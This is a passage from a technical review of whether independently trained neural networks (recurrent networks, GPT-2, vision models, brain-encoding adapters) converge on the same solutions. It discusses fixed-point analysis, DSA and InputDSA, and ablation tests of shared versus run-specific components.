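The researchers compared activity with SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis, and found that networks clustered by architecture and activation function. To compare the layout of the fixed points, they started each network 100 times near each of its fixed points, recorded where it ended up, and drew the results as a graph. For the flip-flop task, these graphs were very similar in all four architectures. In another task, the networks had to add up whichever of two noisy signals a context cue indicated. All the architectures solved it with an approximate line of fixed points, and the network's position along the line stored the running total.

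These results led to the idea that a task largely determines the layout of fixed points, even if the geometry of the activity varies. But the graph comparison required networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks that didn't have the most common number. The discarded networks were less than 10% of the population but were the most likely to have found another solution. The researchers wrote only that the layout "often appears universal". A recent survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), drops the qualification and presents convergence to dynamically equivalent solutions as a general result, although experiments done after the original study contradict it.

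### Several solutions from one recipe

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained 400 simple recurrent networks of 20 to 50 neurons on each of three other tasks. In one task, a network receives a "Ready" pulse and then a "Set" pulse, and must produce a "Go" pulse after the same interval has passed again. Some networks used separate paths through their internal states for the two intervals. Others used one path for both, counting down from the longest trained interval and jumping back to an earlier point when the Set pulse arrived.

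Both methods work for the trained intervals of 20 to 50 steps. With a longer interval, a network that counts down can produce Go before it receives Set. Turner and colleagues summarised each network as a graph of its possible behaviours, including those outside the trained range. Four types of graph covered 93% of the 400 networks. In a second task, networks had to remember the strength of a pulse. Some held the memory at nearly fixed points and others in a continuing oscillation.

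Clustering may miss groups of networks if it uses only ordinary inputs. A classifier that used only activity from the trained intervals predicted a network's type better than chance but often confused the two most common types, whose activity diverged only after the Go pulse. Test inputs should therefore include some beyond the training range, such as longer delays.

Turner's group also tested the context task from 2019 and found only differences of degree. They suggest that the 2019 tasks left less freedom because those tasks required an informative output at every moment, whereas their own three required one only at the end of a trial. Architecture also affected which solutions were common. On the interval task, one type of solution never occurred among the 400 simple networks but was the most common among GRUs, recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the old state to keep.

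Other studies have also found several solutions. In *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, Jarne (2020) trained 50-neuron networks on simple logical operations such as AND and XOR and found both steady and oscillating solutions. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks with the same task and training objective developed different internal structures, although one feature, the relative independence of the neurons that generate the slowest rhythm, mostly recurred.

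### When every seed finds the same solution

Agreement between seeds doesn't establish that a task has only one solution. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks on the context task, with ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales. All 40 stored the running total along lines of fixed points, and a linear map could predict one network's activity from another's almost perfectly.

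The researchers then trained a new network with a penalty for activity that could linearly predict the activity of an earlier one. The penalty excluded the activity that directly produces the output, since it must match in any two networks with the same correct output. The new network used oscillations to solve the task and did not store the total in fixed points. A third network, penalized for resembling either of the first two, also differed from the standard ones. Similar penalties produced flip-flop networks that held their memories without stable fixed points. Changing the random seed alone had not produced these solutions.

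*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026), a follow-up, gives a mathematical example using a linear network that has to reproduce a number after a delay. The task imposes only one equation on all the weights, so it has a vast range of solutions. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds one close to the solution with the smallest weights, which holds the number in a single persistent pattern of activity. A network optimised for low activity instead passes the signal through a long chain of patterns and amplifies it around the time of readout. Comparing ordinary runs would show that they share the persistent pattern, but they share it partly because of the training method.

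### What raises or lowers the variety

The largest recent study of these differences, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* by Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), covered 3,400 networks trained on four tasks, with 50 networks per condition. It compared internal dynamics using dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which fits a linear rule that predicts each network's next state from its recent ones, then measures how much two networks' rules differ after the rotation that best aligns them. It compared weights by measuring the distance between two networks' recurrent weights after reordering the neurons to match as closely as possible. It compared behaviour by measuring how much the error varied between networks when the delay or the whole trial was twice as long as in training.

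| Increasing this | Internal dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning means changing a network's internal features during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Harder tasks require more feature learning, which moves each network's weights further from their starting point and so further from other networks' weights. But harder tasks also make the networks' dynamics more alike. For example, requiring networks to report the size of a difference as well as its sign had this effect. This supports Cao and Yamins's Contravariance Principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

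Huang and colleagues obtained the result for network size by scaling weights and learning rates to hold feature learning constant as networks grew. In standard training, wider networks often learn fewer new features, which can make their dynamics less alike. The results also depend on the measure, because SVCCA did not show the same trends as DSA.

To check that the differences in dynamics were real, the researchers split each network's activity in half and measured the DSA distance between the two halves. This distance was about a tenth as large as the distances between networks. The result is compatible with the near-perfect agreement that Qian and Pehlevan found in the context task, because networks can all use lines of fixed points and still differ measurably in how they move along them. In Qian and Pehlevan's DSA comparison, ordinary networks clustered somewhat by the scale of their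 initial weights, but the penalised networks were much further away.

However, the study reports average distances, which have the same weakness as average correlations. Networks that fall into two tight groups can have the same average distance as networks that are evenly spread. The average can also fall because one solution becomes more common or because the networks within each group become more alike. Huang's group leave for future work tasks that have several distinct solutions.

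In a later summary for the Kempner Institute, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, regularisation or harder tasks for studying common mechanisms, and smaller networks or weaker feature learning for studying individual differences. These changes are useful for designing new experiments, but they can't show what runs of an existing recipe have in common, because they change the recipe.

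### Same input, different starting state

A recurrent network's activity depends on its initial state as well as its input. Suppose a network generates an oscillation that its input doesn't affect. If two copies with identical weights start a quarter of a cycle apart, the correlation between their activity is 0. If every run started at a random point in the cycle, the average cross-run correlation would also be 0, and all of the activity would look run-specific even though the networks were identical.

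Starting every run in the same state can cause the opposite error. Researchers often start with all neurons at zero, as Huang's group did. If several runs then generate the same oscillation from the same point, they correlate at 1, and the oscillation looks like a shared response to the input. But small differences in the dynamics can build up. Two runs whose oscillations differ in frequency by 2% are in opposite phases after 25 cycles, so their correlation over a long recording is close to zero.

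A within-network test shows how much the starting state matters:

1. Choose one trained network and one input sequence, and keep both fixed.
2. Run the network from many starting states. States from the end of other trials are a good choice, because arbitrary ones may lie in regions that the network never visits.
3. Correlate the resulting activity between starts, over the time steps of the input.
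4. Repeat with other input sequences, and average.
5. Compute the cross-run correlation in the same way, with an independently chosen starting state for each run.

In a simple linear network, x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t), where u is the input, consider two runs that receive the same input but start in different states. The difference between them is multiplied by a at every step. With a = 0.9, 12% of it remains after 20 steps and 0.5% after 50, so the input soon determines the activity. With a = 1, as in a network that stores a running total, the difference never shrinks, and in chaotic networks even tiny differences grow.

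The input can also affect how long the starting state matters. In the three-channel flip-flop task, a network that starts with the wrong memory on one channel keeps it until that channel receives a pulse. If each channel has a 5% chance of a pulse at every step, all three have received one by step 60 in 87% of trials and by step 100 in 98%. Leaving out the early steps would remove most of the effect.

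If some effect of the starting state remains, it takes the place of within-run noise in the three-part model. For example, if the within-network correlation is 0.7 and the cross-run correlation is 0.5, then 50% of the variance is shared, 20% is run-specific but repeatable from any start, and 30% depends on the starting state. Unlike real noise, that last part recurs exactly if the network starts in the same state again, and it may hold a memory that the task requires.

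It also helps to compare runs from the same initial state to distinguish the causes of their differences. The all-zero state is convenient because rotating the activity doesn't change it.

| One network, different starts | Different runs, common start | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High correlation | High correlation | The input determines the activity, and runs respond alike |
| High correlation | Low correlation | The input determines the activity, but runs respond differently |
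| Low correlation | High correlation | The starting state has a lasting effect, and runs carry it forward alike |
| Low correlation | Low correlation | The runs may differ in their dynamics, or small differences may have built up |

Another control is to change the input while keeping the starting state the same. If the network settles into the same pattern regardless of starting state or input, the high correlation in the first two rows would not be evidence of input-driven activity.

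### Separating internal dynamics from the response to input

When correlations are low because small differences build up, it is more informative to compare the rules that generate the activity than the activity itself. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) do this in *InputDSA*, which extends DSA to networks that receive input. The method fits each network with the model

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

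where x(t) is the network's state and u(t) is its input. The matrix A describes how the state would evolve without input, and B describes how the input changes it.

The original DSA fits only A, so the input can distort the estimate of A. Suppose a network follows x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t). If the input is random at every step, predicting the next state from the current one gives the correct A of 0.5. If the input changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring steps, the same calculation gives 0.93, which makes the same network's activity appear to decay much more slowly. Adding u(t) to the regression recovers the correct values, A = 0.5 and B = 1. The 3,400-network study used the original DSA, so its distances may partly reflect differences in how networks respond to input.

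#### Estimating and comparing the two matrices

When a researcher can record every neuron and knows the input, ordinary least squares finds the pair of matrices A and B that best predicts the next states from the current states and inputs. This fails when the researcher can record only some neurons, because the input also affects hidden neurons that later influence the recorded ones. InputDSA then uses subspace identification, which first removes the effect of future inputs from future activity and then finds the part of the remainder that past activity and inputs can predict. A singular value decomposition of that part recovers the underlying states, and a regression on these states gives A and B.

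Most networks are nonlinear, so the method usually appends recent past states to the current state before fitting. A linear rule in this larger space can approximate nonlinear dynamics.

To compare two networks, InputDSA places B, AB, A²B and so on side by side in one matrix, K. These are the network's responses to a brief input immediately, one step later, two steps later, and so on. An orthogonal Procrustes fit finds the rotation C that best matches the two networks' responses. The same rotation then gives separate distances for the internal dynamics and the response to input:

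state distance = ‖C A₁ Cᵀ − A₂‖²

input distance = ‖C B₁ − B₂‖²

Using one rotation for both matters, because separate rotations could match A and B in incompatible coordinates.

The match between the K matrices covers only the part of a network that the input can reach. It can therefore be perfect even when two systems are not rotated copies of each other, contrary to the paper's claim. For example, suppose two networks each have two neurons that don't affect each other, and only the first receives input. If the first neurons are identical, the K matrices match perfectly, even if the second neuron's activity fades quickly in one network and slowly in the other. The state distance can still detect this difference, but if several neurons receive no input, the rotation among them is arbitrary, which makes part of the state distance arbitrary too. This limitation matters for networks that generate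 much of their own activity.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems made by combining two versions of A with two versions of B. Each system had 20 dimensions, but the method could observe only two. They used silhouette scores to measure how well each method grouped systems with the same A or the same B.

| Method | Same internal dynamics | Same response to input |
|---|---|---|
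| Original DSA | 0.60 | Not available |
| Least squares for A and B | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace identification for A and B | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Subspace identification also separated the systems best across 100 sets of simulations.

#### Agents that follow a smell

The researchers then applied InputDSA to 15 recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. Each network controlled an artificial fly that had to find the source of an odour plume in the wind. The network received the wind direction and the local odour concentration, and it set the fly's turning rate and speed. The five best networks found the source in 20–65% of test episodes, and the five worst never did.

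The best agents' responses to input were significantly more alike than the worst agents' responses, and the two groups were clearly separated. The groups did not differ significantly in internal dynamics. The input also affected more dimensions of the internal state in the best agents. During training, the best agents' responses to input became more alike, while the worst agents' responses diverged. Clustering these runs by B could therefore reveal groups that clustering by A would miss.

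The evidence is limited because five agents give only ten pairs, which are not independent, and finding no difference in internal dynamics doesn't show that there is none. More importantly, an agent's actions determine what it senses next, so an agent that stays in the plume receives different inputs from one that loses it. A linear fit to a nonlinear network depends on which inputs and states it covers, so two agents with identical weights could have different estimates of B. Playing the same recorded inputs to all the agents, regardless of their actions, would test whether the difference in B remains.

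#### Unknown inputs and nonlinear effects

Feedback of this kind can make it impossible to separate A from B. If the input is always 0.2 times the state, a network with A = 0.5 and B = 1 follows x(t+1) = 0.7 x(t). A network with A = 0.7 and B = 0 behaves identically. A constant input causes a similar problem, because the data don't show what would happen if it changed. Varying the input independently of the state solves both problems.

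Errors in the recorded input shift the estimates in a predictable direction. In the earlier example with the slowly changing input, adding measurement noise as strong as the input moves the least-squares estimate of A from 0.5 to 0.8 and that of B from 1 to 0.3. The network then seems to rely more on its own dynamics than it does. This matters less for a whole artificial network, whose input the researcher controls, than for one part of a larger system or for a brain region.

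Researchers who don't know the true input sometimes use a substitute, such as the position of a limb. Huang's group tried this on networks trained to reach for targets. State distances stayed close to the correct ones even when the substitute was random numbers, but input distances were accurate only when the substitute resembled the true input. A plausible state distance is therefore no evidence that the chosen input was right.

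The model also assumes that the input adds to the state, but in many networks the input gates the state instead. Suppose an input of 1 preserves a memory and an input of 0 erases it, and each occurs half the time. The linear fit gives A = 0.5 and B = 0, which describes a memory that halves at every step and does not depend on the input. Like the average of two groups of runs, this estimate matches neither behaviour. Fitting the model separately for each value of the gate would recover both.

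Other strong nonlinearities may need more past states than the data can support. For example, a linear rule for the current state alone can't represent the eight stable points of a flip-flop network. Before interpreting the distances, a researcher should check that the fitted model predicts new activity better than repeating the last observed state does. Huang's group used this test and a penalty for complexity to choose the number of past states and the size of the model. For the plume agents, they chose 40 past steps and 50 dimensions.

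## Testing what each part does in the network

Activity that recurs in every run must have a common cause, such as the training data, the architecture or the objective. But recurrence doesn't show that the network uses the activity, because later layers may not respond to it or may cancel it. Run-specific activity can also be essential, since two runs may reach the same answer through different intermediate steps.

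To test whether a network uses a component, researchers remove it, which they call ablation, or replace it with other activity.

### Removing a component from one run

A test of the shared and run-specific components could proceed as follows.

1. Estimate both components from several runs, and set aside new inputs for the test.
2. In one run, choose k directions in the layer that are mostly shared and k directions that are mostly run-specific, with the same total variance.
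3. Replace the activity along one set of directions with its average over the inputs, and let the later layers compute the output as usual. Repeat with the other set.
4. Do the same with many random sets of k directions that also have this total variance.
5. Compare the changes in output.
6. Repeat the test in other runs.

If the columns of V are the chosen directions, at right angles and of length 1, the altered activity is

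h′ = h − VVᵀ(h − h̄)

where h is the layer's activity and h̄ is its average. This removes a variance of trace(VᵀWV), where W is the covariance matrix within the run.

The control must match the variance of the removed signal because strong signals usually have larger effects. If a network gives equal weight to two signals with variances of 9 and 1, removing the stronger one changes the output nine times as much in squared terms, whether or not other runs share it. Random directions in a layer usually hold little variance, so researchers may need to mix the layer's strongest directions to build a fair control. For single neurons in a language model, the control neurons should come from the same layers as the removed neurons and match them on activity variance times the squared length of the output weights.

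Step 3 replaces a component's activity with its average instead of zero. If a neuron's activity has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared change from setting it to zero is 26, and 25 of that comes from removing the mean, which is the same for every input. Another option is to copy in the component's value from a different input, which keeps its activity in the normal range.

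*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives a good example of a matched control. When the researchers removed nine SAE features that they had linked to a task that a language model learns from examples in its prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. They then removed nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength, and repeated this 20 times with different features. Accuracy averaged 93.6%, so the number and strength of the removed features explain little of the drop.

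The choice of output measure also affects the result. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested GPT-2 on completing sentences with the right person's name. Removing 15 features that respond to names reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one by 10%, from 3.71 to 3.33 on a logarithmic scale, but accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.4%. Averaging over inputs can hide an effect too. Removing a single feature lowered the preference by 0.67 on average when the name it responds to was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise.

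Step 6 is necessary because effects measured in one run may not carry over to another. In McCann's small bracket-tracking transformers, the causal effects of components correlated between runs at only about 0.5 to 0.7.

### Signals that cancel or have duplicates

Removing several signals together can affect the output differently than removing them one at a time. Suppose two neurons in one layer compute t + w and t − w, where t is shared across runs and w is run-specific, and the next layer adds them to get 2t. Removing w from both neurons leaves the output unchanged, but removing it from only the first gives 2t − w, which is wrong unless w is zero.

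*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's weights into components and counts a component as unimportant for an input if researchers can remove any amount of it without changing the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends this to groups: removing any combination of the unimportant components should leave the output unchanged, not just removing all of them at once. The signal w passes the joint test, which removes everything together, but fails this stricter one. The joint test is enough to show whether the output depends on the run-specific component as a whole, but someone who plans to edit a few neurons needs the stricter test.

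Removing neurons one at a time can also understate their importance. If two neurons carry the same signal and the next layer needs only one of them, removing either alone has no effect, but removing both does. This matters for comparisons between runs because the neurons that recur across GPT-2 models often have near-duplicates within the same model.

### Removing the universal neurons from GPT-2

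In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues removed whole groups of neurons from GPT-2 small models. They counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation with another model, measured over five million tokens of text, was above 0.5. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint.

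The researchers set the output of every universal neuron to zero and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing non-universal neurons changed them very little. The pattern held at all three checkpoints and with cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6.

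The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the control group, which Nandan and colleagues describe as all non-universal neurons. GPT-2 small has 36,864 feedforward neurons, so at 300,000 steps they would have removed about 2,100 universal neurons in one test and about 34,800 others in the comparison. If this description is accurate, the result is more impressive, because the control group was more than 16 times as large. But it would also mean that GPT-2 small could lose 94% of its feedforward neurons, which hold over 60% of the weights outside the embeddings, with little effect. That is hard to believe, so it would be worth checking whether the code removed a smaller sample.

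If the control was a sample of equal size, the conclusion is weaker. For example, if each universal neuron had five times the effect of any other neuron and the effects added up, the 2,100 universal neurons would have a combined effect of 10,500 units, compared with 34,800 for the rest. Universal neurons would matter more individually, but the other neurons would still account for most of the total effect.

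The groups may also differ in variance, because universal neurons tend to be inactive most of the time and then respond very strongly. Nandan's group does not report matching neurons on variance. They repeated the comparison within each layer and universal neurons still had the larger effect, especially in the first layer, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

Even with a perfect control, this experiment would not separate the shared component from the run-specific one, because the non-universal group probably contains a good deal of activity that runs share even though they have no matching neurons.

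### Fifteen adapters on one model

Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, studied the input-driven and run-specific components of a network's final predictions. Their networks predict the activity of 1,000 brain regions in people watching films and television. Each network has a large pretrained model with fixed weights, a small set of added weights called an adapter, and a readout that converts the model's activity into predictions. They trained the adapter and readout with 15 seeds and examined how each adapter changed the original model's predictions.

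The changes correlated at 0.934 between seeds, and the researchers put the shared fraction at 0.939. A gap of about this size would be expected if 0.939 is the variance of the 15-seed mean, uncorrected for the number of seeds, since 0.934 + 0.066/15 is roughly 0.938. The seed-specific part was about 10% of the size of a prediction and correlated with the measured brain activity at −0.003. If it is unrelated to brain activity, averaging it away would raise prediction accuracy by only about 0.5%.

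That near-zero correlation is less informative if it is an average over seeds. Deviations from the mean across seeds sum to zero, so their average covariance with any target is exactly zero. The values for individual seeds would be more informative, because one seed's deviation could correlate positively with the brain data and another's negatively.

The seed-specific part also contributes to the output, so removing it changes every prediction, but including it doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

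Agreement was much lower inside the network than at the output.

| Where Ying and colleagues compared the seeds | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Adapter weights | 0.03 |
| Change in the output of a single module | 0.15 |
| Change in activity after 1 layer | 0.36 |
| Change in activity after 16 layers | 0.60 |
| Change in activity at layer 32, where the readout begins | 0.86 |
| Change in predicted brain activity | 0.93 |

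After the first layer, most of what an adapter does is specific to its seed, yet the adapters end up with nearly the same predictions. The early seed-specific changes may well be how each network arrives at those shared predictions. The finding that the seed-specific part carries no signal applies to the final predictions, and extending it to these earlier layers would require an ablation there.

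The researchers ran one replacement test, pairing an adapter with a readout trained for a different seed. This lowered the score, a correlation of about 0.326, by 0.0012 or 0.0024 depending on how they fitted the readout. They describe both losses as within the variation between seeds, but elsewhere they give 0.00077 as the smallest difference they can reliably detect. The losses are 3% and 7% of what the adapter adds to the score, so each readout seems to depend slightly on its own adapter.

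All 15 networks started from the same pretrained model, so the shared fraction describes fine-tuning.

### Shared dimensions in vision models

Mahner and colleagues measured importance inside the network and found no advantage for shared activity. For each of their 162 vision models, they approximated the similarity matrix S of the layer just before the output as WWᵀ, where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension that gives every photograph a score. One dimension might give high scores to photographs of animals, and another to photographs of red objects.

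For each pair of models, the researchers matched the dimensions one-to-one. The universality of dimension k in model m is its average squared cosine similarity with its partners in the other 161 models:

universality(m, k) = average over m′ of cos²(w_mk, w_m′k′)

Unrelated dimensions still have some similarity because all the entries are positive, so the researchers corrected the scores by shuffling the photographs. Corrected scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The ranking of the models changed little when they used a different set of photographs (a rank correlation of 0.81) or only a fifth of the models (0.97).

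People looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no common theme in 4% of the most universal dimensions and 78% of the least universal ones. Universal dimensions mostly separated object categories, while model-specific ones varied mostly within categories.

To measure each dimension's importance, the researchers removed it and calculated how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduced the similarity matrix. Importance was almost unrelated to universality, with a rank correlation of 0.01 across all dimensions and a median correlation of 0.08 within models.

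The researchers didn't remove anything from a running network, so this result only describes how the models represent photographs. The output layer might ignore a dimension that shapes the similarity matrix, or rely on one that barely affects it. Universal dimensions did better on a different measure, predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Predictions from the universal half of each model's dimensions were right 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the model-specific half and 33% for chance.

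The 162 models also differ in architecture, training objective and data, so a "model-specific" dimension may still recur across runs of the same model. A network trained to estimate depth may develop the same depth-related dimensions with every seed, and those dimensions would score low on universality because few other models have them. Consistent with this, networks that shared an architecture but had each learned a different visual task had average universality scores of 0.05 to 0.12, depending on the type of task, while the median for all models was 0.22. Training each model with several seeds would show how many of the model-specific dimensions come from the architecture, objective and data rather than from the individual run.

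### Stable features that failed a causal test

A feature can also recur in every seed without having a detectable effect on the task. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo studied the language model Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They used crosscoders, which are like SAEs but learn one set of features from the activity of two models at once, and picked out the features that belonged mainly to one model. These features reappeared when the researchers retrained the crosscoder with new seeds, so they looked like good candidates for what reinforcement learning had changed.

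The researchers then removed the features in 100 paired tests and compared the effect with removing random features of the same magnitude. They couldn't detect a specific effect on the mathematics task, but with 100 pairs they could easily have missed a moderate one, such as a true drop of five percentage points. If each problem counts as right or wrong, a two-sided sign test can't reach the 5% level unless at least six answers change, and six are enough only if they all change in the same direction.

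Other controls suggest where such features can come from. None of 12 crosscoders produced model-specific features when both sides received identical activity from the original model. When the two sides received activity from the same model on different halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as in the real comparison, and these were about as stable across seeds. Stability across seeds therefore doesn't show whether a feature reflects a real change in the model or a mismatch in the data. The seeds are the crosscoder's, so the study doesn't show whether the features would recur in a second language model trained the same way.

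### Unstable attention heads

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 kinds of small language model, most with 50 seeds each. They scored each head by how closely its attention pattern matched that of the best-matching head in the same layer of the other runs. They also set each head's output to zero, one head at a time, and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

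If shared heads contributed most to the network's performance, removing a stable head should reduce performance more than removing an unstable one. In deeper layers, the researchers found that removing unstable heads tended to do more damage, though they describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. Many of these models have only eight heads per layer, and a correlation over eight points has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant on its own.

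Similar heads may explain part of the pattern. The heads in middle layers were the least stable and the least like their neighbours, while early and late layers contained more heads that resembled one another. When researchers remove one head at a time, a similar head can partly compensate, so they may underestimate the importance of heads in early and late layers. The stability score also covers only attention patterns, and two heads with the same pattern could pass on different information.

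### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things.

| Study | What differed between copies | Measure of importance | Did the shared part matter more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* | Language model | Change in predictions after removal | Yes, if the control is sound |
| Ying and colleagues | Seed of the adapter and readout | Correlation of predictions with brain data | Yes, at the output |
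| Mahner and colleagues | Architecture, objective and data | Share of similarity structure | No |
| Mahner and colleagues | Architecture, objective and data | Prediction of human judgments | Yes, slightly |
| Fujisawa and Kondo | Seed of the crosscoder | Specific effect on a task after removal | Stable features had no detectable effect |
| Bali and colleagues | Seed of the language model | Rise in perplexity after removal | No, and perhaps less in deep layers |

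A single network could produce most of these results at once. Suppose a layer carries three uncorrelated signals, and the correct answer is 3a.

| Signal | Variance in the layer | Output weight | Variance in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, shared | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| b, shared | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| u, run-specific | 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The shared and run-specific signals each hold half of the layer's variance, so they would appear equally important in a measure based on the layer's activity. The run-specific signal, u, accounts for only 12% of the variance in the output, so an ablation study would attribute most of the output to the shared part. The contribution of u is uncorrelated with the correct answer, and removing it would make the network more accurate. Signal b recurs in every run, but removing it has no effect.

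The example also shows why "shared" is too broad a category for an ablation. Removing a and b together has a large effect, but all of it comes from a. To learn which shared signals the network uses, researchers have to test them separately as well as together.

None of these studies removed both the shared and the run-specific component from the same run and compared the effects with a control of equal variance. The public sets of small language models trained with ten seeds would be enough for this test. Reporting the change in predictions alongside the change in loss would help, because a component like u affects the predictions without improving them. Running the test at several depths would show whether run-specific activity matters more in the middle of the network than at its output, as the adapter results suggest.
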